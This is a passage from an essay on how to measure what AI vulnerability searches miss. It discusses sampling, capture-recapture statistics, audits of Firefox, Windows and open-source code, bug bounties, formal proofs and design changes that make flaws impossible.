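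According to Mitchell's *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (2026), the models made 446 reports. Echo removed duplicates, false positives, documented behaviour and issues that an attacker couldn't reach, which left 121. Of these, 100 were found by only one model each, 20 by two models and one by all three. IT Business Net's *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026) still calls the 121 "potential security issues", so some may not be real flaws.

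Part of the disagreement is probably ordinary variation between runs. In PROBE, two runs of the same model shared only about 60% of their findings. Another part comes from different judgements about what counts as a flaw. GLM-5.3 rated one issue critical, Mythos rated it high, and Echo rated it low after testing. GPT-5.6 Sol evidently found the same issue but dismissed it as documented behaviour, so this was not a miss.

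The biggest reason may be that the search was open-ended. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws of all kinds, and two models each report 50 of them at random. On average, they will share only two or three. If both models instead look for one known pattern with 20 instances, and each has a 95% chance of finding any given instance, they will share about 18 on average, even if their misses are independent. Echo's result therefore may not carry over to a search for one known pattern, where every model has the same rule and can work through the same list of candidates.

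Paina and colleagues' results also suggest that models are more alike than Echo's comparison makes them look. When GPT-5.6 Luna always missed a bug, another model had a 5% chance of finding it. That chance would have been 12% to 17% if the models had picked bugs at random within each type. Models can therefore have similar blind spots and still produce very different lists, as long as there are far more bugs to find than any one model reports.

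Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* describes Echo as a software supply chain company. Its co-founder told Mitchell that running several models is "only the beginning" and that fixes then have to reach thousands of software components. A company in that business benefits if people believe any single search leaves many flaws behind. The counts may still be right, but this interest is a reason to want counts from another source too.

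Using more models is still worthwhile. GLM-5.3 cost about $22 to run and found validated issues that Mythos, at $303, had missed. A second model can show that the first search was incomplete by finding a true instance it missed, but finding nothing new doesn't show that the search was complete, because both models may have missed the same instances.

### Planting flaws in the code

A more direct method is to plant a known number of flaws in a copy of the program, run the search, and count how many of them it finds. The share found is an estimate of recall if the planted flaws are as hard to find as the real ones.

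*Estimating the Number of Defects in Source Code* (2022), a blog post, gives an example in which testing finds six of 15 planted flaws, along with 29 real ones. Recall on the planted flaws is 40%, so the 29 real flaws should be about 40% of the real total. That makes the total about 73, with about 44 still undiscovered. The post gives 53 undiscovered flaws because it also counts the nine planted ones that testing missed, but whoever planted those can remove them.

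With so few planted flaws, the estimate is very rough. Finding six of the 15 is consistent with a true recall of 16% to 68%, and so with a real total of 43 to 178.

Showing that a search finds nearly every instance takes hundreds of planted flaws. If a search finds all of 20 planted flaws, its recall could still be as low as 86%, at 95% confidence. It would have to find all of about 300 to show, with the same confidence, that its recall is at least 99%.

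A bigger problem is that the planted flaws may be easier to find than the real ones. People plant the forms of a mistake that they can think of. The agents in Li and colleagues' test didn't know that `nlmsg_new` reserves memory, and a person who didn't know this wouldn't plant a leak that involves it. A language model could plant far more flaws, but it may favour forms that language models easily recognise.

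The planter also has to make sure that each flaw is really there, which Pushkar and colleagues simply assumed in their scoring.

### Reading a sample of the rejected candidates

If the search starts from a list of candidates, a person can check a random sample of those the model rejected. Suppose a query lists 2,000 calls. The model flags 100, of which 60 are true instances, and rejects the other 1,900. A reviewer reads 100 of the rejected calls, chosen at random, and finds two more instances. Two percent of 1,900 is 38, so the model probably missed about 38 instances, and its recall was about 60 out of 98, or 61%.

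This estimate is also rough, since two out of 100 is consistent with anywhere from about five to 134 missed instances. But the check uses real code, so it doesn't depend on anyone's ability to write realistic flaws. It also covers the model's blind spots, as long as the reviewer doesn't share them.

Reading a sample of the rejected calls is a much better way to find out that a search missed many instances than to confirm that it missed none. If the reviewer finds no instances in 100 rejected calls, there could still be about 56 among all 1,900. If only two instances remained, the reviewer would have to read about 1,475 calls, or 78% of the rejected calls, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Being certain that none remain would mean reading all 1,900, which is the work that using the model was supposed to avoid.

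The sample also can't reveal a place that was never on the list. If the query missed a wrapper, calls through it are neither flagged nor rejected.

People seldom publish checks of how many instances an AI search missed. Wu and colleagues report no such check for the 126,096 candidates that BugStone did not flag. The closest example, Yang and colleagues' test of the model that sorts KNighter's reports, included only seven real bugs.

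Many systems reject candidates at several stages, and each stage can lose a true instance. Kodus' *We ran 20 experiments to improve AI code review recall* describes a commercial review tool in which one step suggests possible bugs, another investigates them, and filters then select which to post as comments. The company's original benchmark covered mostly the posted comments, so when a known bug was missing, nobody could tell which stage had lost it. Kodus then began recording the candidates before the final filters. A defender could sample those in the same way to learn whether to improve the search or loosen the filters.

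### Estimating from the overlap between two reviewers

In *capture-recapture*, biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, researchers first applied the method in 1992 to software inspections, in which people read code or design documents to find defects.

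El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, explain the version for two reviewers who work separately. If one finds *a* defects, the other finds *b*, and *m* defects appear on both lists, then the estimated total is

*N* ≈ *ab* / *m*.

Suppose Ana finds 15 instances of a flaw, Ben finds 12, and nine are on both lists. Ana found nine of Ben's 12, or 75%. If her 15 are also 75% of all the instances, there are 20 in total. Together they found 18 different instances, so they both missed about two.

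The formula rests on several assumptions:

- Ana and Ben work independently, so an instance that Ana found is no more likely than any other to be on Ben's list.
- Neither reviewer finds some instances more easily than others. One of them may be better overall.
- Both read the same version of the code.
- Every report is correct, and someone has worked out which reports describe the same instance.

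The formula also works poorly with small numbers, and it divides by zero if the lists don't overlap. A correction by the statistician Douglas Chapman avoids this by adding one to each count and subtracting one from the result. In the example, it gives 16 × 13 / 10 − 1, or 19.8.

El-Emam and Laitenberger tested six such estimators on simulated inspections with 30 defects each, and Chapman's did best. But they used the estimates to decide whether an inspection had found enough of the defects, with the threshold set at 57% or 70%, and a rough estimate is often good enough for that. In one of their examples, reviewers find 20 of 30 defects and the estimated total is 24. The estimated share found is 83% and the true share is 67%, so with a threshold of 57% both lead to the same decision. For someone who wants every instance, estimating that four defects were missed when ten were is a serious error,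 and even an estimate of zero wouldn't prove that none were missed.

### How shared blind spots hide the misses

Suppose the program in the example also contains ten instances behind a wrapper that neither Ana nor Ben recognises. Their lists don't change, so the estimate is still 20, but the true total is now 30. The estimate leaves out instances that neither reviewer can find.

The estimate can also be badly wrong when the hard instances can be found but rarely are. Suppose there are 20 easy instances, which each of two reviewers finds 90% of the time, and ten hard ones, which each finds 10% of the time. On average, each reviewer finds 19 instances, and about 16.3 are on both lists. The estimate is 19 × 19 / 16.3, or about 22. Together the reviewers find nearly 22 of the 30 instances, so they miss about eight, although the estimate implies that they found almost all of them.

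The two reviewers overlap heavily because they both find the easy instances, and the formula treats this overlap as evidence that they are thorough. In general, if both reviewers find the same instances easy and the same ones hard, the estimate comes to roughly

*N* / (1 + *v*²),

where *N* is now the true total and *v* is the standard deviation of the instances' chances of being found, divided by their average chance. The more the instances differ in difficulty, the lower the estimate.

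Two runs of the same model are therefore a poor pair of reviewers. Two different models are better, but PROBE's results suggest that many of the same bugs are still hard for both. An AI reviewer may also share errors with the AI that wrote the code. A person and a model, or a model and a query, would probably be more independent.

The estimate can also be too high. If Ana mostly reads one half of the program and Ben the other, few instances will be on both lists, even if both reviewers are thorough. False reports also raise the estimate if each reviewer makes different ones, because they lengthen both lists without adding to the overlap.

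Both kinds of error may occur in practice. *Evaluation of capture-recapture models* describes a test on real requirements documents, which set out what a program should do. The defects were accidental mistakes made in writing the documents. The estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two, but the researchers still found the estimates useful for deciding whether a document needed another inspection.

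### Ten runs of the same AI search

Little published work applies these methods to AI code review. The closest is an analysis by Paina and colleagues of ten runs of GPT-5.6 Luna on the PROBE projects. The runs produced 27,737 reports, or 7,472 distinct findings after the researchers merged duplicates.

The simplest model they tried gives every finding the same chance of turning up in a run, an assumption much like the one in the two-reviewer formula. The best fit was a chance of about 35%. At that rate, ten runs would turn up almost 99% of everything Luna could report, which would total 7,577 findings, only 105 more than it had already reported. But the last five runs had added 1,783 new findings, so it is very unlikely that only 105 were left.

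A different model fitted much better. In this model, some findings recur in almost every run, and there is a long tail of rare ones that any single run is unlikely to report. The tail never ends, and in the long run each doubling of the number of runs would add about 22% more findings.

However, a repository has a finite number of bugs. Paina and colleagues point out that if new findings kept arriving forever, almost all of them would eventually be false. A steady flow of new reports therefore doesn't prove that many real bugs remain. To find out, someone would have to check a sample of the latest reports.

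These findings cover every kind of bug. The tail should be much shorter for a single flaw pattern, because a program contains a limited number of calls to any one function. The two-reviewer formula might work better in that case, but nobody seems to have published a test of it on an AI search for one pattern.

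## What large audits and bug bounties show

Several large programs have been searched by AI more than once, which gives a rough check on how complete each search was. If a later search finds a bug that was already there during an earlier one, the earlier search missed it. Most of these audits looked for any kind of security bug, so they are better evidence of how much a search misses overall than of how reliably AI finds every instance of one known flaw.

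### One flaw in SQLite

Google's Big Sleep team chose variant analysis partly because it saw attackers repeatedly exploiting variants of flaws that developers had already patched. In the passage that Willison quotes, the team concluded that fuzzing was failing to catch these variants and that searching for them by hand was worth an attacker's effort.

By November 2024, the team had used a system built around Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro model to find an unreported flaw in SQLite. The flaw was a stack buffer underflow, in which a program accesses memory just before the start of a block reserved for it. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw before it reached a release.

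This was an impressive result for a 2024 model, because people had already tested SQLite heavily, but it was only one find.

### Two searches of Firefox

*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-documented case, a two-week search of Firefox by Anthropic using Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic first asked the model to reproduce old Firefox vulnerabilities. It reproduced a high percentage of them, but it might have seen some in its training data, so Anthropic moved on to unknown bugs in the current version.

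The researchers began with the JavaScript engine, which runs the code that web pages send to the browser. After 20 minutes the model reported a use-after-free bug. By the time they had checked and submitted it, the model had produced 50 more inputs that crashed the engine. They scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files in total and sent Mozilla 112 reports. These included 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity.

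Mozilla then built its own system, which it describes in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. Each job runs on a temporary virtual machine and looks for bugs in one target file. The instruction amounts to "there is a bug in this part of the code, please find it", followed by a request for a test case that triggers the bug. The system runs the test case, so it can dismiss suspected bugs that the model fails to reproduce. It also removes duplicates of known bugs before engineers see the reports.

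In Mozilla's earlier experiments, models such as GPT-4 only read the code, and they produced too many false reports to be practical. Mozilla's Brian Grinstead told TechRadar that the new system had "almost no false positives".

Giving each file its own job prevents an agent from reading a few files and declaring the whole project done. However, Mozilla chooses which files and functions to search, based on human judgement and automated signals, so a file that isn't selected gets no job of its own.

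Requiring a test case probably also lowers recall, because the system loses any real bug that the model flags but can't trigger. Something similar happened with symbolic execution in Anthropic's test on logic bugs.

Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 bugs that Mozilla credits to Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla rated 180 of them high-severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs across all its April releases, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

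| Source of the bugs fixed in April 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| The same system with other models | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other techniques | about 37 |
| Total | 423 |

One of these bugs had been in the code for an HTML element for 15 years. Another had been in the code for XSLT, a language for transforming documents, for 20 years, and was one of several high-severity bugs that Mozilla fixed there. In one area, the model's repeated attempts failed because Mozilla had already changed the browser's design to block that whole class of attack.

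Anthropic's first search had missed many bugs. If most of the 271 bugs were already in Firefox in February, the first search had found 22 out of nearly 300, or less than 10%. The comparison is rough because the first search lasted only two weeks and the two totals may count bugs differently. The stronger model explains only some of the difference, because Mozilla also found many unknown vulnerabilities with Opus 4.6, the model Anthropic had used, after building its own system around it.

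### What the April search left

Mozilla wrote at the time that it had not found all of Firefox's latent bugs. Its advisory for the next version, Firefox 151, lists memory errors that were present in Firefox 150 (Mozilla, 2026).

In August, Firefox 154 fixed several bugs in areas the earlier searches had covered. Mozilla (2026) credits Amy Burnett of OpenAI with reporting use-after-free bugs in the JavaScript engine's garbage collector, which reclaims unused memory, and in its support for WebAssembly, a format for compiled programs on web pages. Burnett also reported one in the core code that represents a page inside the browser. Two weeks later, Mozilla fixed another use-after-free bug in the garbage collector, reported by a different researcher (Mozilla, 2026).

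These bugs may not have existed in April, since Firefox's developers change the code constantly. Mozilla's long-term versions give better evidence of a bug's age. These are older versions of Firefox that still get security fixes from Mozilla, for organisations that want few other changes. If a fix also has to go into the version based on Firefox 115, from 2023, the bug probably dates from then or earlier, although a later patch to that version could have introduced it.

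The advisory for Firefox 154 includes a group of such bugs. Mozilla staff found them, and some showed signs of memory corruption. The ALT Linux distribution's update notice *ALT-PU-2026-13707-6* (2026) lists two more that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 157.

| Fixed in | Date | Bug | Oldest supported version that needed the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 154 | August 18 | Group of bugs found by Mozilla | Firefox 115 (2023) |
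| Firefox 157 | September 29 | Undefined behaviour in the code for data streams | Firefox 115 (2023) |
| Firefox 157 | September 29 | Use after free in the core page code | Firefox 140 (2025) |

All of these bugs were therefore probably in Firefox during the April search. That search either didn't cover the right code, didn't identify the bugs, or couldn't produce a test case. Mozilla's public notices give only a line or so for most bugs, so outsiders can't tell which happened. They also can't tell whether the two use-after-free bugs in the garbage collector are instances of one mistake or just the same type of bug.

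Totals are harder to compare across releases because Mozilla has changed how it reports the bugs it finds internally. Firefox 150 listed all 316 of these bugs under just three CVE identifiers, but Mozilla has since begun to publish a separate advisory for each one (Braun and Kerschbaumer, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, 2026). Firefox 159 arrived in late October with 167 security patches (Arghire, *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*, 2026), 108 of them for high-severity flaws (Security NEXT, *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開*, 2026). Braun and Kerschbaumer warn that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security.

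Firefox 159 fixed 167 individual bugs, about half as many as Firefox 150. But Mozilla sped up its releases in September, and four new versions came out in the eight weeks before October 27. If 167 is typical for two weeks, Mozilla was still fixing more than 300 bugs a month half a year after the April search. One release is weak evidence for a monthly rate, and some of the bugs must be new. Still, these numbers show no sign that Firefox is close to running out of bugs.

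Mozilla had been searching its own code with leading models for months when a different company's model also found more flaws. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026) reports 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws in November, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber, New AI Model Designed To Detect Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes them as high-severity.

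### A safe copy next to an unsafe one

Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* is more informative than the Firefox notices, which rarely reveal what two bugs have in common. It describes MDASH, a system that uses more than 100 specialised agents, running on several models, to search code and critique each other's findings. The system then tries to trigger each bug with a real input. It helped Microsoft's researchers find 16 vulnerabilities in Windows' networking and login code, four of them critical. Microsoft explains two of the finds in detail and has patched both.

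The first flaw was in the service that manages keys for encrypted connections. The code copied a record that contained a pointer to a block of memory, so both records pointed to the same block and the program released it twice. Elsewhere in the same code, a programmer had made the same kind of copy but added the step that makes it safe. Microsoft calls this correct version the strongest evidence that the unsafe copy was a bug.

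The second was in the code that handles internet traffic. A function gave up its claim on a shared object and then used the object again, when another part of Windows might already have deleted it. Elsewhere, the code performed the same operation correctly, taking everything it needed from the object before giving up its claim.

In both cases, the code already contained a safe version, but reviewers had still missed the unsafe one. Microsoft doesn't say whether either safe version was a fix for an earlier bug. If so, the fix missed another instance. Either way, a defender can start a search from correct code as well as from a patch, by looking for similar places that lack the same safeguard.

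BugStone judges one function at a time, which would make both bugs hard to catch. The first involves six source files. In the second, both steps are in one function, but the danger depends on what other parts of Windows may do between them. According to Microsoft, a model that sees only a single function can't detect bugs like these. Microsoft is testing MDASH with customers, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the claim is consistent with the errors that Wu and colleagues traced to missing context.

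Microsoft also measured recall, which few companies do. It ran MDASH on old versions of two Windows components and checked whether the system found vulnerabilities that Microsoft had confirmed over the following five years. It also ran MDASH on a practice driver from its job interviews. The driver contains 21 planted flaws and has never been public. The last column is calculated from the number of cases, at 95% confidence.

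| Code searched | Known flaws | Found | True recall could be as low as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging driver (`clfs.sys`) | 28 | 27 (96%) | 82% |
| Network driver (`tcpip.sys`) | 7 | 7 (100%) | 65% |
| Interview driver | 21 | 21 (100%) | 87% |

These recall figures are among the best for any AI search and far above those on PROBE, but Microsoft's task was easier because it searched single components and looked only for security flaws.

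Microsoft also built the specialised agents by studying past vulnerabilities and their patches. If these included any of the 35 historical cases, the agents had an advantage they wouldn't have with a new bug. The team also wrote a tool that builds the files needed to trigger the logging driver's bugs. The interview driver avoids the problem of familiar bugs, but people planted its flaws for job candidates to find. Microsoft cautions that MDASH might not find the next 38 bugs in the logging driver at the same rate.

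The system also reproduced 88% of the 1,507 known vulnerabilities in CyberGym, a public benchmark that gives a short description of each one. It sometimes searched the wrong part of the code, and 82% of these errors came from vague descriptions that named neither a file nor a function. A precise description of the flaw therefore still matters a lot, even for a system this large.

### More findings than people can check

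ProPublica, a news organisation, obtained a recording and slides from an internal Microsoft meeting in May 2026. In April alone, Mythos had found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within organisations, and it found more in the first half of May. The slides don't include the share of reports that turned out to be wrong. Hans Andersen, an engineering manager, told the meeting that the bugs were "not profound and exotic, but they're real".

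The SharePoint team planned to fix the critical bugs first, the important ones in August, and roughly 300 moderate ones after that. Ranking bugs by severity is normal practice, but it can put instances of the same flaw on different schedules. The same missing check may be critical where anyone on the internet can reach it and moderate where only a logged-in user can. If a company fixes the first and postpones the second, it knowingly leaves an instance unfixed, and attackers can learn the pattern from the first patch.

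Moderate bugs can also be more dangerous than they look. Vinh Nguyen, an adviser to Anthropic and former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, told ProPublica that attackers can combine four minor flaws into a serious one. Microsoft replied that it has long taken such combinations into account. On July 14 it released patches for more than 600 bugs. Only seven were rated low or moderate, and attackers were already exploiting one of them.

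Anthropic's search of open-source software is even larger. The table shows the running totals that Anthropic (2026) publishes for it, as of November 2, 2026, for all Claude models.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reported directly, without that review | 3,225 |
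| Known to be patched | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but this figure is a generous measure of precision. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that it includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because the affected code normally never runs.

The figure may not apply to the other candidates either. About 28,000 have not been reviewed by outsiders or reported directly to a maintainer. The firms did not review a random sample, because Anthropic gives priority to critical and high-severity findings. If the models' most serious claims are also the best supported, a smaller share of the rest will be valid.

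None of these totals measures recall. The 5,087 reports cover 680 projects, an average of about seven each. Seven could be nearly all the serious flaws in a small library or a tiny fraction of those in the Linux kernel.

Some of the published entries look like instances of one pattern. In two entries for Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, a request fails to clean up properly and leaves behind a reference to a temporary object that no longer exists. The search evidently found more than one instance of this flaw, but the entries don't show how many similar requests Wireshark handles or whether anyone checked the rest.

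Anthropic lowered several of its totals in November after finding that many reported findings duplicated its other findings. Removing duplicates saves maintainers time, but two reports of the same mistake in different places can look like one bug reported twice. If a system merges them, a maintainer may fix one place and never learn of the other. Microsoft's system can avoid this by grouping findings by the patch that would fix them, which keeps reports separate when they need separate changes.

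Anthropic describes human review as now the slowest step in the process, and maintainers are known to have patched only about 12% of the reported findings. An instance that is found but never reviewed leaves a defender almost as exposed as one that nobody found.

### What a bounty pays for

Bug bounty programmes pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. They bring in many searchers with different tools and habits, so in principle they are a good check on a company's own search. Around the beginning of 2026, though, many open-source projects saw AI-written reports mainly as a nuisance. Mozilla points out that it takes much more time and effort to work out that a reported "problem" isn't real than to ask a model for one.

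The quality of reports then improved quickly. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team* still called the record of AI-assisted reports mixed, but said that Anthropic's were different because each came with a small test case, which let Mozilla's engineers reproduce the bug quickly. Within a few months, Mozilla said it was receiving significantly more reports from outside.

Some programmes changed their rules in response. In March 2026, Mozilla shifted its rewards towards novel flaws and the most serious classes of vulnerability, citing the growing number of AI-assisted reports. Anthropic requires a working demonstration of every flaw reported to its own bounty programme, and reserves the right to close false or theoretical reports written by AI.

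These rules make sense for the people who read the reports, but they discourage complete searches. Suppose an outsider notices that one of 197 calls to a function lacks a necessary check. The outsider can demonstrate that flaw today and collect the reward. Reading the other 196 calls first takes longer, and somebody else may report the flaw in the meantime. If the company treats all the unchecked calls as a single bug, the extra work may earn nothing. A list of 20 suspicious calls without demonstrations could count as a theoretical report.

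Searching for variants sometimes earns a bounty, as when Google paid Zheng and colleagues for the instances they found. But bounty programs don't pay anyone for checking every place and reporting that nothing is left.

If reports of a flaw stop coming in, outsiders may have found every instance, or they may have moved on to something that pays better. It's hard to tell which, because the company usually doesn't know which parts of the code they read.

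Duplicate reports are more informative than an absence of reports because they show that separate searchers are finding the same bugs. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, noticed that maintainers had patched several of Anthropic's findings before Anthropic reported them. Some maintainers may have found the bugs themselves. In one case, another group, AISLE, had found a flaw in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it.

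A company could use such overlaps to estimate its own recall. Outsiders reported 41 of the bugs that Mozilla fixed in April. If Mozilla's system had independently found 30 of those 41, for example, its recall on the kinds of bugs that outsiders find would be about 73%. Mozilla compares new findings with known bugs, so it may have the data to calculate its actual recall, but it hasn't published a figure.

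Such an estimate would probably be too high, because many outsiders now use the same few models as the companies whose code they search, and so tend to miss the same flaws.

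## Proving that no instance is left or making the flaw impossible

The checks described so far can show that a search missed instances, but they can't confirm that it found them all unless someone reads every candidate. A defender who needs that assurance can try to prove that the program contains no instance of the flaw, or change the program so that the flaw can't occur.

### Finding nothing and proving there is nothing

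*Formal verification* means producing a machine-checked proof that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) contrasts the "for all" claims of formal verification with the "exists" claims of testing. A single crash shows that a bug exists. A million runs without a crash are evidence that the program is sound, but the next input might still break it.

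A proof can show that a program has no instance of a flaw without testing every input. Suppose a program reads a positive whole number, divides it by 100, and uses the remainder as a position in an array with positions 0 to 99. The remainder is always between 0 and 99, so the program never reads outside the array, whatever number it is given.

Some static analysers are also designed to give this kind of certainty. An analysis is *sound* for a flaw if it never clears a faulty place, so its recall is 100% as long as its assumptions hold. Nobody would need to reread the places that a sound analyser clears, unlike those that Llama 4 cleared in the Linux kernel. CodeQL isn't sound, because it missed the cron-utils flaw when nobody had listed the dangerous function as a sink.

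The hard part of making a sound tool is getting it to clear most of the harmless places in a program. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a tool that flags every line never clears a faulty one.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, sets a mathematical limit on how good such a tool can be. If a property concerns what programs do, and some programs have it while others don't, no tool can correctly tell for every possible program whether that program has it.

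No checker can always tell whether a program will release the same block of memory twice. If we take any program that never releases memory and add lines at the end that release one block twice, the new program makes the mistake exactly when the original reaches its end. A checker that always worked could therefore tell whether any such program ever finishes, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this in every case.

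So any tool that accepts all programs must sometimes miss an instance, raise a false alarm or fail to answer. This applies to AI models as much as to CodeQL, however capable the models become.

The theorem still allows proofs that one particular program is free of a flaw, and it allows sound tools that raise false alarms. It doesn't apply to questions about a program's text. For example, a compiler can always check whether a file contains a call to a function with a certain name, because this doesn't require predicting what the program will do.

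### Turning fuzz tests into proofs

Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs fuzz tests on open-source libraries. Each test has an entry point, a small program that passes the fuzzer's input to part of a library.

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, announced that Claude had turned many of these tests into proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) covers 123 libraries, with 239 entry points between them according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). For each entry point, the statement to prove was roughly this:

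*For every input smaller than 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.*

An assertion is a check that programmers write into the code, which fails if something they expect to be true is false.

A fuzz test is a convenient starting point for a proof because it already specifies which code to run and what counts as a failure. The fuzzer tries only a sample of inputs, while the proof has to cover all of them. Testing every input is impossible because the number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits.

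Claude wrote the proofs for Rocq, a program that checks mathematical arguments. Rocq's kernel, its core part, checked each proof against the statement it was supposed to establish. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains that language models suit this work because if a model makes something up, the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again. In BugStone, by contrast, a wrong answer from the model could mean that an instance was never found.

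The checker also keeps the model from stopping too early, which agents did when they audited whole projects. Rocq rejects any proof that is missing a case, so the model can't finish until it has dealt with every case in the statement.

These proofs are very long. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives a total of about 180 million lines, with about 600,000 for a compiled program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives the same total, but Keles writes of a billion lines.

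Older proofs were long too. According to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), the proofs for CompCert, a verified C compiler, have eight times as many lines as the compiler. But experts had to work on proofs like those for years, whereas Anthropic's project took a few weeks. Rocq checks the 180 million lines, so nobody has to read them.

Like Mythos 5's informal proofs, these attempts exposed bugs. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing hadn't caught. One was a buffer overflow in the XML library libexpat, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory. Verifying critical parts of the Monad blockchain also exposed bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had overlooked, according to category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss*. This is the account of the company that did the verification, and stronger models have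 come out since.

### What the proofs don't cover

Claude proved these properties for programs compiled for RISC-V, a family of processors, and running on a mathematical model of Linux with a fixed amount of memory. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic and Theorem's caveat that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM". Most users therefore run different compiled programs from the ones in the proofs. The proofs are still good evidence about the versions people use, because a mistake in the source code would often affect both, but they don't guarantee that those versions have the same properties.

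Each program in the model has a single thread, meaning it does one thing at a time, so the proofs don't cover timing conflicts between threads. They also leave out faulty hardware and dynamic linking, in which a program loads shared libraries when it runs.

The proofs apply to 239 entry points, and a library may have functions that none of these reach. Claude couldn't prove some other targets, and Anthropic is publishing the statements for those too. Any remaining bugs may well be concentrated in these targets, though a failed proof doesn't mean there is a bug. Some targets needed code changes before the proof worked, so anyone still running the old code has no guarantee.

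"Exits normally" is also a weak requirement. A compression library could return the wrong file every time and still meet it, unless the fuzz test includes an assertion that compares the files.

Sometimes a proof's assumptions exclude the flaw that a defender is worried about. Leip's company, Zellic, and its partner V12 published a proof covering complete runs of a program on an x86 processor. It assumes that Linux never refuses certain requests for more memory. Insu Yun's flaw, the missing check on a new work queue, does harm only when there isn't enough memory. A proof that assumes memory is always available could therefore succeed on a program with many unchecked calls like that one.

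Leip's result also shows why researchers might begin with RISC-V. Even a simple x86 program runs a lot of complicated code before it starts its own work. The function `strcmp`, which compares two pieces of text, has 316 instructions and 45 jumps in Leip's proof, compared with 14 instructions and four jumps in the RISC-V version from a simpler library.

### The part that people still have to check

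People still have to check the statement being proved and the model of the computer. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used Google DeepMind's AI agents to verify security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. These properties went well beyond the absence of crashes and included forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys still can't read older messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine descriptions that people have to trust. This reduces what people need to review 250-fold, but 26,000 lines is still a lot to read, and a mistake in them could undermine the result without the checker detecting it.

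Bugs can also occur in the software that a verified program depends on. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, by kirancodes, describes fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib and finding a buffer overflow in the runtime of Lean, the language and proof checker used for it. A runtime is the supporting code a program needs to run. Proofs about compiled programs, like Anthropic's and Zellic's, reduce this risk because they cover the instructions the processor carries out. They also remove the need to trust the compiler.

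Another part of Anthropic's project shows why testing remains useful. This part produced an interpreter for a subset of Python, proven to follow a formal description of how standard Python behaves. The proof can't establish that the description is right, so the project also ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both this interpreter and the standard one. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the roughly 850 differences were known edge cases.

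Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that AI has made proofs easier to produce, so the bottleneck is now deciding what to prove. They work for a company that sells verification, but a proof does depend on how the flaw pattern is worded, just as rules and queries do. Keles wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties proved. For a flaw pattern, that would mean naming the flaw, the code covered and the assumptions.

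### Changing the design instead

A defender doesn't need a list of instances if the program's design makes the mistake harmless or impossible.

Mozilla changed Firefox to prevent a flaw called prototype pollution. In JavaScript, many objects inherit their behaviour from a shared object called a prototype. An attacker who can alter the prototype can change how all those objects behave. Security researchers had found several ways to use this in Firefox's privileged main process to escape the sandbox, the barrier that confines code from websites. Instead of fixing each one, Mozilla froze the prototypes by default, so that code can't alter them.

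When Mozilla later had AI models attack Firefox, it found many attempts to use this route in its logs, and the new design had blocked them. That is better evidence than a search that found nothing, because the models tried the right attack and it failed. It doesn't prove that no exception exists. Freezing prototypes also doesn't block other ways out of the sandbox, and the models found several, including some that depended on precise timing between processes.

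A protective barrier can have flaws of its own. Firefox uses RLBox to confine some outside libraries, so that an attacker who exploits a bug in one of them can't take over the process it runs in. An AI model bypassed this confinement by exploiting a gap in the checks on values passed from the confined library to the rest of the browser. Still, defenders have much less code to check in the barrier than in all the libraries behind it, which also makes the barrier a good candidate for a proof.

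### Rules that the compiler enforces

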